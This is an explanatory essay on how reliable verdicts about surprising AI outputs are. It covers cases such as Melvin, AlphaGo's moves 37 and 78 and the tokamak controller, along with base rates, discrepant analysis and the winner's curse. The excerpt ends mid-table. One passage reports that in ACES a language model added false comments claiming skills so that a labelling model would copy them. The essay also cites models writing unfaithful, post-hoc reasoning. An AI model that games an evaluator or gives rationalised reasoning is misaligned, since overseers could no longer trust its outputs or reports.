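# How Reliable Are Verdicts That a Surprising AI Output Was Correct?

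## What it means to say that a surprising output was right

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes produce outputs that specialists did not expect and would have advised against, such as a move in a board game, a layout for a physics experiment, a mathematical proof, or a new use for an old drug. A verdict is a decision, made after seeing the output, about whether it was right. People may accept a wrong output because things turned out well or because someone thought of a clever reason for it, or they may reject a right one because it looks like a mistake. How reliable a verdict is depends on what "right" means in that case and on what evidence the judges had.

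### A result that looked like a bug

In the mid-2010s Mario Krenn, then a doctoral student in Vienna, wrote a program called Melvin to design experiments in quantum optics. It combined virtual laboratory equipment (lasers, beam splitters, crystals that emit photons in pairs) and calculated the quantum state that each combination would produce. Krenn wanted entangled photons, which share a single quantum state, so measuring one fixes the state of the other. Entanglement can have different numbers of dimensions, which Krenn explained using colours for *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour by Dharna, Lu and colleagues. In a two-dimensional pair both photons are red or both are green, and a third dimension adds the possibility that both are blue. Two crystals that each emit three-dimensional pairs should therefore give at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions,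 but Melvin returned a design with ten.

Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* reports that Krenn's first thought was "My program has a bug because the solution cannot exist." It also quotes Aephraim Steinberg, a Toronto physicist who had not worked on the project, calling the result "a gorgeous first example" of what such machines could make possible.

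Melvin's design stayed the same while the physicists' understanding of it changed. Krenn had assumed that each crystal would contribute one pair of photons. Some days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, showed that in Melvin's layout either the first crystal emitted all the photons or the second one did. The two possibilities were in superposition, so the photons' origin became one more property to entangle. Leonard Mandel's group had used a similar trick in a simpler experiment in 1991, which Krenn had not known about. *Entanglement by Path Identity* (Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues, 2016) turned the trick into a general method.

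A laboratory test of the recipe came three years later. Kysela, Erhard and colleagues (2019), in *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity*, lined up three crystals, none of which produces entangled photons by itself, and overlapped the photons' paths. They measured three-dimensional entangled states that matched the intended ones with an average fidelity of 87.5%, where 100% would be a perfect match. This was strong support for the method, though Krenn and Zeilinger were both on the team and the experiment did not rebuild Melvin's ten-dimensional design. (A calculation by hand is enough to show that the design was no bug, since Melvin's result was itself a calculation.)

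### Four claims in one word

Someone who declares an output right may be making any of four claims:

- a good result followed;
- the output was at least as good as the alternatives;
- it was sound given what was known at the time;
- it was right for the reason offered.

They can differ even on an ordinary car journey. A driver is hurrying to catch a train, and the navigation app recommends leaving the motorway for a country lane, with the message "accident ahead".

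Suppose the driver catches the train. The result is good, even though there was no accident, the app's own traffic data showed a clear motorway, and staying on it would have saved ten minutes.

If a water main bursts and closes the motorway just after the driver turns off, the lane becomes the fastest route available. The driver still misses the train, there was still no accident, and all the data favoured the motorway when the app gave its advice.

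Advice can be sound when it is given and still turn out badly. Suppose a navigation app sends a driver down a country lane because phone data shows that roadworks have slowed motorway traffic to a crawl. The jam then clears, a tractor blocks the lane, and the driver misses a train they would have caught by taking the motorway.

Finally, make the accident real, so that the lane does avoid it. The accident costs motorway traffic five minutes and the lane adds twenty, and the app has both figures. The driver misses the train. The reason offered was true and did count in favour of the lane, but it was much too small. (Usually people mean something stronger by "right for the reason offered", namely that the output was right in one of the other ways and that the stated reason is why.)

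The same distinctions apply to real cases. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to control the plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, in Lausanne. The network held the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists there had thought impossible. It did this partly with coils meant for another purpose, and the strategy strained the machine so much that the Lausanne team asked the researchers not to use it again. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers then took those coils away from the controller, retrained it, and got control of the plasma without the strain. The first strategy had therefore produced a good result even though a better strategy was available. Whether it was sound given what was known depends on whose knowledge counts, because the engineers knew about the mechanical strain but the controller had no information about it. This ambiguity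 is common with AI outputs because the system and the people judging it seldom have the same information.

The drug baricitinib shows how hard the claim about reasons can be to settle. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used an AI-enhanced map of biomedical knowledge to propose this arthritis drug as a treatment for patients with the virus. They offered two reasons, according to *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, a 2026 review: the drug calms inflammation by blocking enzymes called JAK1 and JAK2, and it might also hinder the virus from entering cells by blocking other enzymes, including AAK1. *Immunomodulatory approaches in managing lung inflammation in COVID‐19* raised a reasonable objection, that blocking JAK enzymes might also block the body's antiviral response. Richardson, Robinson and colleagues (2022) report in *The AI-Assisted Identification and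 Clinical Efficacy of Baricitinib* that the World Health Organization later strongly recommended the drug because it reduces the risk of death. Two of the four worked for BenevolentAI, the company behind the proposal.

Laboratory studies confirmed that the drug acts on AAK1, but they do not show that hindering the virus saved anyone. Reducing inflammation would lower the death rate by itself, and Richardson and colleagues write that in severe cases only modulating the immune reaction has done so. The proposal was right about the drug, but half of the reasoning behind it may have had nothing to do with why the drug worked.

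### What a verdict can rest on

Judges have three things to go on: the outcome, an explanation, and an independent check.

The outcome is the easiest thing to see, but it does not show whether luck produced it or whether something else would have done better. Outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known at the time, makes both questions easy to overlook. Repetition helps rule out luck, but even a long run of good outcomes is evidence only about the conditions that produced it. Diplodocus, a program from Meta, plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which the players may not talk. As Germany, traditionally a land power, it built fleets and left its border with France weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on a related Meta program, told Dharna and colleagues that this was extremely effective in practice. Zijlstra explained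 that most French players did not attack because they thought a Germany full of fleets was no threat to them. The results therefore depended partly on a misreading that opponents could learn to correct. Zijlstra suspects that experienced players would improve their average results by copying the opening, but still does not play it in full.

An explanation connects an output to a reason, which an outcome cannot do, but explanations are easy to produce. After move 37, the most famous move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, staff watching in London spent an hour or two "discussing and rationalizing" what the plan might be, as one of them recalled. A rationalisation here means a reason found after the fact that makes an output seem right without being evidence that it is. Psychologists mostly apply the word to people's accounts of their own conduct, but *When Rituals Fail* distinguishes a narrow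 meaning, a belief made up after an action, from a broad one, any justification people produce to reconcile what they expected with what happened. The broad meaning fits the judge of a surprising output fairly well. People also do not always give up a verdict when their reasons for it fail. *Motivated explanation* describes interviews about moral questions in which people often kept affirming a judgement after every reason they gave for it had failed.

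Language models can produce any number of such reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined pairs of yes-or-no questions that reverse the same comparison, so that the correct answer to one is yes and to the other is no. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and changed their arguments to justify it, for instance by applying a different geographical standard to each question. One answer in each such pair was therefore wrong but still came with an argument. Some developers deliberately have models produce this kind of reasoning. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies a technique in which a model is given a question and a fixed answer and writes a coherent path from one to the other. A fluent explanation from a machine can also increase automation bias, people's tendency to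 follow a machine's advice when other evidence they have contradicts it.

One way to detect a rationalisation is to ask whether the judge could have found an equally good reason for a different output. Krenn's explanation of Melvin's design does well on this test because it led to predictions that could have turned out false. It also led to new designs worked out by hand, including one in which four crystals with overlapping paths should make either all four detectors click or none. A team led by Lan-Tian Feng in China, working with Krenn, built that setup on a single chip and collected data for more than 16 hours. Krenn reports that several groups have since observed effects of this kind.

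At that point the explanation has led to an independent check, a test of the output whose result does not depend on the AI's explanation or on the judge's wish to make sense of it. Independence is easy to lose. In a system called ACES, which Dharna and colleagues also describe, one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills that each puzzle required. In one experiment, the first model began placing a comment above its code that claimed impressive skills, though the code was simple and unrelated to them. The second model copied the claims into its labels. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments, so that the second model saw only the code.

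Even a properly independent check covers only what it measures. The tokamak controller passed a test of whether it kept the plasma stable, but the test did not measure the strain on the machine. The check can also be wrong. And it usually cannot establish whether an output was reasonable given what was known at the time. A gamble can pay off, or even prove to be the best available move, and still have been unreasonable for someone who could not have known that.

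### Surprise, and the fact behind the verdict

An output is surprising if competent experts would have given it a low probability, or judged it wrong, before they saw it. The best evidence of surprise is an expectation recorded beforehand. Go players, for example, had long regarded an early invasion at the 3-3 point, a way of seizing a corner of the board, as bad play in the opening. This was standard teaching before AlphaGo existed, so the evidence of surprise doesn't depend on anyone's memory of their reaction. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional, commented on the American Go Association's record of one game that the early invasion had been "shocking" when AlphaGo tried it in two of sixty games. In a later series of fifty games, AlphaGo played it about forty times.

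A recorded expectation still has to be about the same thing as the output. DeepMind's commentary explains that AlphaGo left out some of the exchanges in the textbook version of the invasion, so the sequence with the bad reputation was not quite the one AlphaGo played. (The commentary also pronounces the new version "sound on deeper inspection", which is a developer's verdict on its own program.)

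Surprise that people reconstruct afterwards is weaker evidence because they can understate or overstate it. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known, makes them remember less surprise than they felt. The pleasure of telling a good discovery story makes them exaggerate it. Krenn's two accounts also give different dates. *AI Finds A Way* places the ten-dimensional result around March 2014, while Scientific American has Krenn puzzling over the printouts in early 2016. The discrepancy does not affect the physics, but it weakens claims about what experts believed before they saw the output. The limit of nine dimensions is better evidence than the remembered shock, since anyone can work it out again from two crystals with three dimensions each.

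Whether an output was right depends on the ground truth, the fact that would settle the question, which may be impossible to observe. In practice, judges use a reference standard, the best available stand-in for the ground truth, such as a biopsy, a stronger program or a panel of experts. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a reporting guideline for studies of medical tests, defines the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition, and reserves "gold standard" for a method free of error. People who build AI systems often use "ground truth" for the labels in their data, even when a label is one radiologist's opinion. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* notes that the 2024 update of CLAIM, a checklist for research on AI in medical imaging, replaced the term with "reference standard".

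Surgery was long the gold standard for diagnosing endometriosis, a disease in which tissue resembling the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. *The problem with the 'truth'* (Deslandes, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that surgeons can miss the disease because they cannot see inside an ovary that contains a cyst, deep lesions lie buried under scar tissue, and some shallow lesions are transparent. Pathologists have found it under the microscope in tissue that looked normal. Surgeons can also report disease that isn't there, because patients and colleagues expect them to remove anything that looks remotely abnormal. So if an AI system reports endometriosis on a scan and the surgeon then finds none, the surgeon's finding is evidence against the system, possibly good evidence, but it should not be called the ground truth.

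This suggests a practical way to test any verdict, which is to see whether it held up under a better check. A check is better if it comes closer to the ground truth than the earlier one did and its result doesn't depend on the earlier verdict. Krenn's verdict of a "bug" lasted a few days. The later praise has held up better, at least as praise for the method, which worked when Kysela and colleagues tried it with real crystals. Many verdicts never get a better check, and we can judge those only by the record of similar verdicts that did.

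## How base rates, judging errors and selection of cases affect a verdict

Three numbers help in judging an unchecked verdict by the record of similar ones. The first is the base rate, which is the share of surprising outputs of that kind that are right. The other two are the share of right outputs that the judges accept and the share of wrong outputs that they accept, called their false acceptance rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, combines the three into the probability that an accepted output is right.

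### What an acceptance or a rejection is worth

The inputs here are illustrative. Suppose 30% of surprising outputs of some kind are right, and judges accept 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 300 are right and 700 are wrong. The judges accept 270 of the right ones and 280 of the wrong ones, so an accepted output has a 49% chance of being right:

P(right, given accepted) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.27 / 0.55 ≈ 0.49

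These judges recognise nine out of ten right outputs, but only about half of the outputs they accept are right. Training them to recognise every right output would raise that share only to 52%. Cutting their false acceptance rate from 40% to 5% would raise it to 89% (0.27/0.305).

Rejections seem much more reliable in this example. The judges reject 30 right outputs and 420 wrong ones, so only 7% of the rejected outputs were right (0.03/0.45). But this percentage depends on the base rate. In the table, the judges still accept 90% of right outputs, while the other two inputs vary.

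| Base rate | False acceptance rate | Accepted outputs that are right | Rejected outputs that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| 5% | 5% | 49% | 1% |
| 30% | 40% | 49% | 7% |
| 30% | 5% | 89% | 4% |
| 80% | 40% | 90% | 40% |
| 80% | 5% | 99% | 30% |

If an AI system improves until most of its surprising outputs are right, its judges' rejections become much more likely to be wrong, even though the judges are as accurate as before.

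Medicine has the same problem with a test's positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that have the condition. The National Research Council's *Diagnosis and Control of Johne's Disease* (2003), a report on an intestinal infection of cattle, advises against comparing tests by their predictive values, because these depend on how common the infection is in the group tested. Similarly, a panel whose acceptances were correct 90% of the time on one kind of AI output may do far worse on another kind where correct outputs are rarer.

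Odds make it easier to see what a second opinion adds. A base rate of 30% means odds of 3 to 7 that an output is right. New evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the output is right than if it is wrong. An acceptance by the original judges has a ratio of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, which raises the probability to 49%. If a second panel with the same error rates also accepts the output, and its errors are independent of the first panel's, the odds go up by another factor of 2.25 and the probability reaches 68%. If the second panel just repeats the first panel's verdict, its acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 49%.

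### What one good outcome is worth

The same arithmetic applies to outcomes. Suppose, again for illustration, that a strong player who makes an odd-looking move goes on to win 90% of games if the move was sound and 85% if it was unsound, since a strong player can usually recover from a mistake. The likelihood ratio of a win is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. If the probability that the move was sound was 30% before the result was known, a win raises it to about 31% (0.27/0.865).

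A loss would be stronger evidence. Its likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.15 would lower the probability from 30% to 22%. But this player seldom loses, so most games provide only the weaker evidence.

Playing the move in more games settles the question only slowly. If the move is sound and the player tries it in 280 games, with the expected 252 wins and 28 losses, the probability that it is sound rises to 90%. Even this result assumes that opponents don't learn how to answer the move.

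One outcome can be strong evidence that an output was right if that outcome would otherwise be very unlikely. Suppose a prediction has an 80% chance of coming true if the idea behind it is right and a 2% chance if it is wrong. If the idea had a 30% chance of being right before the test, a single success raises that to 94%. The four-crystal experiment that followed from Krenn's explanation of Melvin's design was closer to this kind of evidence, because there was little reason to expect its result without that explanation.

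### Re-testing only the disagreements

Base rates and error rates have to come from studies in which somebody checks a batch of outputs. Rechecking only the disputed cases takes less work than checking everything, and medical laboratories have done this since at least 1984, according to *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998). This practice is called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution.

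A new test for an infection may be better than the old one, but if researchers score it against the old test, every infection that only the new test finds counts as a false alarm. They have good reason to correct this, so they send the specimens on which the two tests disagree to a third test, the resolver, and change the old test's result wherever the resolver contradicts it. Then they recalculate the new test's score.

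In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, works through an example with 220 people. The last column gives people's true condition, which researchers would not normally know for everyone.

| New test | Old test | People | People who have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
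| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

The tests agree on 211 people, or 95.9%. A perfect resolver then examines the other nine. It confirms all five positives that only the new test found and shows that three of the four people whom only the old test flagged do not have the condition. After these eight corrections, the apparent agreement is 219 out of 220, or 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 people they agreed on, and nobody has checked those cases.

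The counts also give the new test's sensitivity (the share of people with the condition who test positive) and its specificity (the share of people without it who test negative).

| | Scored against the old test | After resolving disagreements | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |

The original sensitivity estimate was already too high, and a perfect resolver increased the error. The specificity estimate moved closer to the true value but overshot it.

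The FDA points out that resolving the disagreements by tossing a coin would also improve the apparent agreement. With nine disagreements, the coin would favour the new test 4.5 times on average, raising the agreement from 95.9% to about 98%. The agreement would stay the same only if all nine tosses went against the new test, which has a 1 in 512 chance.

A little algebra shows why the score can never fall. Let *a* be the number of people who are positive on both tests, *b* the number positive only on the new test, *c* the number positive only on the old test, and *d* the number negative on both, with *n* people in all. Suppose the resolver favours the new test in *x* of the *b* cases and *y* of the *c* cases. Then:

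- agreement goes from (*a* + *d*)/*n* to (*a* + *d* + *x* + *y*)/*n*;
- sensitivity goes from *a*/(*a* + *c*) to (*a* + *x*)/(*a* + *x* + *c* − *y*);
- specificity goes from *d*/(*d* + *b*) to (*d* + *y*)/(*d* + *y* + *b* − *x*).

Neither *x* nor *y* can be negative, so agreement cannot fall. Sensitivity cannot fall either, because apparent hits grow from *a* to *a* + *x* while apparent misses shrink from *c* to *c* − *y*. By the same reasoning, specificity cannot fall. All of this holds whether or not the resolver is right. The score could fall only if someone found a mistake among the agreements, which the procedure does not recheck.

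Alonzo and Pepe show how much this can matter with real data from 324 men and women at two clinics in China and Taiwan. Researchers there compared a quick test for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, with the older method of growing the bacteria in a culture. The quick test detected 20 of the 23 infections found by culture, a sensitivity of 87.0%. Resolving the ten disagreements between the two tests with PCR, which copies and detects the bacteria's DNA, raised the figure to 92.3%.

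PCR results were also available for the 294 people who had tested negative on both methods, and two of them were positive. Alonzo and Pepe then counted a person as infected if either culture or PCR was positive, regardless of the quick test result. By that standard the quick test's sensitivity was 82.8%, lower than the figure before any resolving. If PCR had been positive for nine of the 294 (3%) instead of two, the sensitivity would have been 66.7%.

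### The case for discrepant analysis, and the reply

However, leaving the old test's mistakes in place can distort the measured accuracy of a new test. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, mention a hypothetical test that detects 98% of cases but appears to detect only 67.1% because the standard it is scored against makes errors.

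Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, gave discrepant analysis a qualified defence on these grounds. They considered DNA-based tests for chlamydia, which can detect infections that culture misses. They concluded that, for such tests, the bias in specificity after discrepant analysis is small and generally less than the bias from relying on culture alone. The FDA's invented example fits this conclusion, since its specificity estimate ended up nearer the truth.

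Their conclusion about sensitivity was much less reassuring, because it depends critically on whether culture is never wrong or just rarely wrong when it reports an infection. Suppose 50 people out of 1,000 are infected and culture gives a false positive for 1% of the other 950. That is nine or ten healthy people, whom the new test correctly clears. In the version of the method that Green and colleagues describe, laboratories retest only the specimens that are positive on the new test and negative on culture, so these people are still counted as infections that the new test missed. This lowers the new test's estimated sensitivity, while infections that both tests missed raise it, and the two errors need not cancel.

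A resolved score is never lower than the original score, but it can be lower than the true one. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the bias is usually upward. Hawkins and colleagues add that either score may be closer to the truth. In their made-up data, the resolved score is closer. The new test's sensitivity is 90% against the old test and would be 98.6% after resolving all the disagreements, and the best estimate of the true value is 95.6%. In the FDA's example, resolving moved the sensitivity further from the true value.

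The critics reply that a researcher who has looked only at the disagreements cannot tell which of these situations applies. Alonzo and Pepe also object in principle, because the new test helps decide which results get corrected, so it helps set the standard by which it is judged. They are especially concerned about resolvers that tend to make the same kind of mistake as the new test. The FDA calls the method "a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect standard. In nonbinding guidance, it tells manufacturers to report the original results and not to calculate accuracy from the revised ones. For an unbiased estimate, the agency wants the resolver to be a proper reference standard and to examine at least some of the agreements.

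That need not take many extra tests. In the example by Hawkins and colleagues, a perfect resolver examines 800 of 3,000 specimens, with 200 chosen at random from each of the four combinations of results. Each group's results are then weighted by its share of the 3,000. The resulting estimate of sensitivity is about as precise as one from applying the resolver to 1,450 specimens chosen without this sorting.

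The critics seem to have won the argument about method, though laboratories have not always followed their advice. Two years after the guidance appeared, *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* (2009) reported that one of the assay's two components had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 96% before disagreements were retested, and 100% for both afterwards. By contrast, *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) describes follow-up tests on disputed specimens but leaves the performance figures unchanged. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* (2024) still gives discrepant testing as an example of a practice that introduces bias.

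### When the dispute is between an AI system and experts

The "new test" can just as well be a program. *Automated Scoring of Chromogenic Media for Detection of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus* (2016) compared software that reads photographs of bacterial cultures with the readings of laboratory technologists. When the two disagreed, the image went back to a supervisor or laboratory director. These reviewers put the disagreements down to residue that had coloured the plate, colonies of a borderline colour, or colonies that the technologist had missed. The missed colonies are a real point in the software's favour. But if the software and the technologist had both missed a colony, no one would have sent that image back. (A 2024 evaluation of similar software, *Automated detection of methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus with the MRSA CHROM imaging application*, followed the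 FDA's guidance.)

Suppose an AI system and a panel of experts classify 1,000 scans and disagree on 40. If the experts' answers are the standard, the AI system scores 96%. A reviewer then reopens the 40 disputed scans and decides each one by tossing a coin. On average, 20 go the AI system's way and its score rises to 98%. The experts' score would rise by the same amount if the AI system's answers were the standard and the reviewer corrected those. Reviewing only the disagreements therefore inflates the score of whichever side is being evaluated, and a reviewer with no ability could produce the finding that "experts were wrong in half of the disputed cases".

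With a good reference standard, such a review can still show which side is right more often. Where two judges give the same yes-or-no answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements can separate them. In the FDA's example, the resolver agrees with the new test eight times and the old test once, and the new test does make seven fewer errors. But the disagreements alone would make it seem that the old test is wrong eight times as often. Both tests also made the same seven errors, which brings the totals to fifteen for the old test and eight for the new one, so the old test is wrong about twice as often.

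This matters for surprising outputs because most of them are disagreements with experts. Checking all of them, or a random sample, against a good reference standard gives a fair estimate of the base rate, but not of the AI system's overall accuracy. In breast screening, for instance, following up the cases that only the AI system flagged can show how many were cancers, but not how many cancers both the AI system and the radiologists missed.

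### Famous cases

Often nobody has checked a random sample, and people reason from the cases they have heard of. People retell memorable successes, but a surprising output that was simply a mistake is usually known only to those who discarded it. AlphaGo's move 37 might be much less famous if AlphaGo had lost the game.

Selective retelling can greatly distort the record. Suppose there have been 1,000 surprising outputs and 300 were right. If people retell 20% of the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones, 60 successes and 7 failures become well known, so about 90% of the famous cases are successes. Now suppose only 50 of the 1,000 were right, and people retell 20% of the right ones and 0.1% of the wrong ones. About ten successes and one failure become well known, which is again roughly 90% successes. The famous cases look much the same in both examples, although the base rate is 30% in the first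 and 5% in the second.

Selection can also overrepresent failures, since a ridiculous or dangerous AI error makes a good story too. A collection such as the 26 anecdotes from Dharna and colleagues is useful for learning what can happen and how people reacted, but counting its successes does not give a base rate.

For a better record, researchers would log every output that experts call surprising before anyone knows whether it is correct, and then check all of them or a random sample. The FDA similarly asks studies of medical tests to report how many people the researchers planned to test, how many they tested, and how many they left out of the analysis. It also warns against dropping unclear results, and suggests as one option calculating the figures twice, counting the unclear results as positive the first time and as negative the second. If 30 of 100 surprising outputs proved right, 50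 proved wrong and 20 remain unsettled, this method gives a base rate between 30% and 50%. Dropping the unsettled ones would give 37.5%, which looks more precise than it is.

### The winner's curse

Selection also happens within a single project. An AI system may produce hundreds of candidate drugs or designs, and researchers pursue the one that scores best. On average that score is too high, even if the scoring method has no bias. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win it.

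Suppose ten proposals are each worth 50 points, and an assessor scores each one either 10 points too high or 10 points too low, independently and with equal probability. The assessor is unbiased, because the errors cancel out on average. But the top score will be 60, 10 points more than the proposal is worth, unless all ten errors are negative. The chance of that is 1 in 1,024.

Choosing the winner may still be the right decision. If each proposal is equally likely to be worth 50 or 60 and the errors are the same as before, a proposal that scores 70 must be worth 60. It is as good as any proposal on the list, even though it is worth 10 less than its score.

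The problem can get worse as the number of proposals grows. Suppose again that every proposal is worth 50, but that the judging errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of ten proposals will score about 65 on average, the best of a hundred about 75, and the best of a thousand about 82. A system that easily generates more proposals can therefore raise the winning score without producing better proposals.

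Researchers can remove this exaggeration by assessing the winner again, using a check whose errors are unrelated to the first score. In this example the second score will average 50, however many proposals there were. They should then use the second score alone, because averaging it with the first would keep half of the exaggeration.

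## Game moves checked by stronger engines and exact solutions

Moves in board games are unusually easy to reassess. The position in which a program made a famous move is fully recorded, so anyone can give it to a stronger program years later, and that program has no information about who won or what commentators wrote. For a few kinds of position, a computer can calculate the best move exactly, which is an even better check.

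### How an engine arrives at a move

An engine is a program that plays a board game and scores positions and moves. AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search. Google DeepMind's own account, *AlphaGo*, describes a policy network that proposes the next move and a value network that predicts the winner. The program trained first on thousands of expert games, then on games between different versions of itself.

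The search explores a tree of possible continuations. At each position it follows the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of the continuations tried after that move, and P is the policy network's probability for the move. The search has tried this move n times and all moves in the position N times in total, and the constant c sets how much weight untried moves get. At first the search chooses moves mostly by P. As n grows, the second term shrinks and the choice depends mostly on Q. AlphaGo then plays the move its search has tried most often.

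A move with a tiny P can therefore still be chosen, but only if the search tries it and the results are good. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, found nothing in DeepMind's technical paper that guarantees every legal move is tried at least once.

Most later reviews of AlphaGo's games use KataGo, an open-source engine by David Wu. It estimates the score in points as well as the chance of winning, so a reviewer can compare the estimates before and after a move, or for two alternative moves. KataGo's evaluations are more reliable than those of the commentators in 2016 because it plays far better than they do. But it may share some of AlphaGo's errors, because it builds on the method of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo.

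### Move 37

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, in Seoul in March 2016. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line, but professionals, who knew the shape well, played it nearer the edge.

Google DeepMind writes that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used". Bailey explains this low probability as an estimate that a human would play there, although DeepMind's wording suggests AlphaGo's own chance of playing it. AlphaGo's search chose the move anyway because its estimated value (Q) was high, and Bailey reasons that this high value must have come from AlphaGo's games against itself. The 1 in 10,000 figure is good evidence that the move was surprising, because the network produced it before anyone had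 reacted. But a network that predicts human moves also gives low probabilities to pointless moves, so the figure is no evidence of whether the move was good.

People first thought somebody had made a clerical error. Michael Redmond, commentating in English, put the stone on the demonstration board and then moved it to a more normal place. Commentators then said they didn't understand the move, later that such moves were bad, and then that it might be rather good. Lee took about 15 minutes to reply. Bailey recalls that once the shock wore off, commentators called the move "beautiful" and "creative". Lee said the move changed his mind about AlphaGo, which he had thought of as merely a machine that calculated probabilities.

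AlphaGo won the game, but a single win is weak evidence about any one move, because a strong player is about as likely to win whether or not that move was good. Google DeepMind nevertheless calls the move "pivotal" and credits it with helping AlphaGo win.

KataGo's analysis makes AlphaGo's move look less dramatic. In AI Sensei's review of the game, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made another exchange first and then played the same move. KataGo's main developer reports that a recent network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. KataGo's evaluation hardly changes over that move and the next two or three, Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options about equally good.

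The 0.01% and 25% figures measure different things, so the increase doesn't by itself show that the move's reputation rose. AlphaGo's 0.01% estimated how likely a person was to play the move. KataGo is trained on its own games, so its 25% is closer to a prediction of what its own search will choose.

An engine's evaluation already assumes good play from both sides, so it stays flat even after the only winning move if the engine had found that move. The evidence against calling the move "pivotal" is that other moves were about as good.

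The first verdict on move 37, that it was a mistake, and the later one, that it decided the game, were both wrong. The move was right in the sense that it was at least as good as the alternatives, give or take a small margin. It was also sound given the information AlphaGo had, since its own search had rated the move highly. Nobody has really tested the reasons people offered for it. KataGo's developer thinks the move depends on a broad feel for which positions will turn out well 50 or 100 moves later, and that a genuine explanation in words may not be possible.

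### Move 78

Lee was behind in the fourth game when he played a wedge, a stone placed between two of the opponent's, in the middle of the board. AlphaGo replied badly and lost, which gave Lee his only win of the match. Google DeepMind describes the move, nicknamed "God's Touch", as just as inventive as move 37 and gives it the same odds, 1 in 10,000.

Players quickly found a flaw in Lee Sedol's wedge. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a discussion among amateurs, Solomon argued that AlphaGo should have replied at a different neighbouring point and that Lee would then have been worse off. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, tweeted during the match that the mistake was AlphaGo's reply, move 79, though the program's estimate of its chances did not fall until about move 87. One participant in the discussion noticed that Hassabis later stopped calling move 79 a mistake and praised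 the wedge instead, and attributed the change to good public relations.

The better reply was hard to see. An Younggil, a professional who was watching, said afterwards that he had missed it. In the clips that Solomon posted, Gu Li and Ke Jie, two of the world's leading players, review the wedge without looking at that reply.

A later review with a stronger engine supported the sceptics. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo keeps a comfortable lead after the wedge. Leela Zero, another open-source program, missed the best reply to the wedge when an amateur gave it the position in 2018, making the same mistake as AlphaGo, but AlphaGo's side still won when Leela Zero played both sides.

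The wedge therefore did not turn a lost position into a won one, but that does not mean Lee had a better move. A move is sound if no other move gives a better result against the best replies. When every move loses against the best replies, they all pass this test, and the player's best chance of winning is the move that this particular opponent is most likely to answer wrongly. Solomon accepts that the wedge had a good answer but still calls it Lee's best move, because it made the position as complicated as possible and was the most likely to draw a mistake.

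Suppose, using invented numbers, that Lee would beat AlphaGo 2% of the time after a quiet move and 30% of the time after the wedge. The wedge would then make him 15 times as likely to win, even though it loses to correct play. Lee's win is also better evidence that the wedge improved his chances than AlphaGo's win was that move 37 improved its chances, because Lee was otherwise so unlikely to beat AlphaGo from a losing position.

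This is only one game. Running the same version of AlphaGo from that position many times would give a real estimate, but DeepMind never released that version. One participant in the discussion expected the program to repeat its mistake if Lee repeated his moves, though Bailey's account of the randomness in AlphaGo's search makes that less certain.

### How good is KataGo as a judge?

Nobody has solved Go on a full-size board, so nobody can compare KataGo with perfect play in general. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) makes the comparison for endgames in which most of the board already belongs to one side or the other and only small, separate battles remain. An exact solver analyses each battle on its own, then works out which move is best overall.

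Husna and Müller's hardest test used 22 problems from a 1994 book on the mathematics of Go. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point, the smallest possible margin, if both sides play perfectly. They counted a move as correct if it was one of the optimal moves, and averaged the results of five runs. The table gives results for the stronger of the two networks they tried. A search of 100 visits is very small.

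| Positions | Number | Correct without search | Correct with 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
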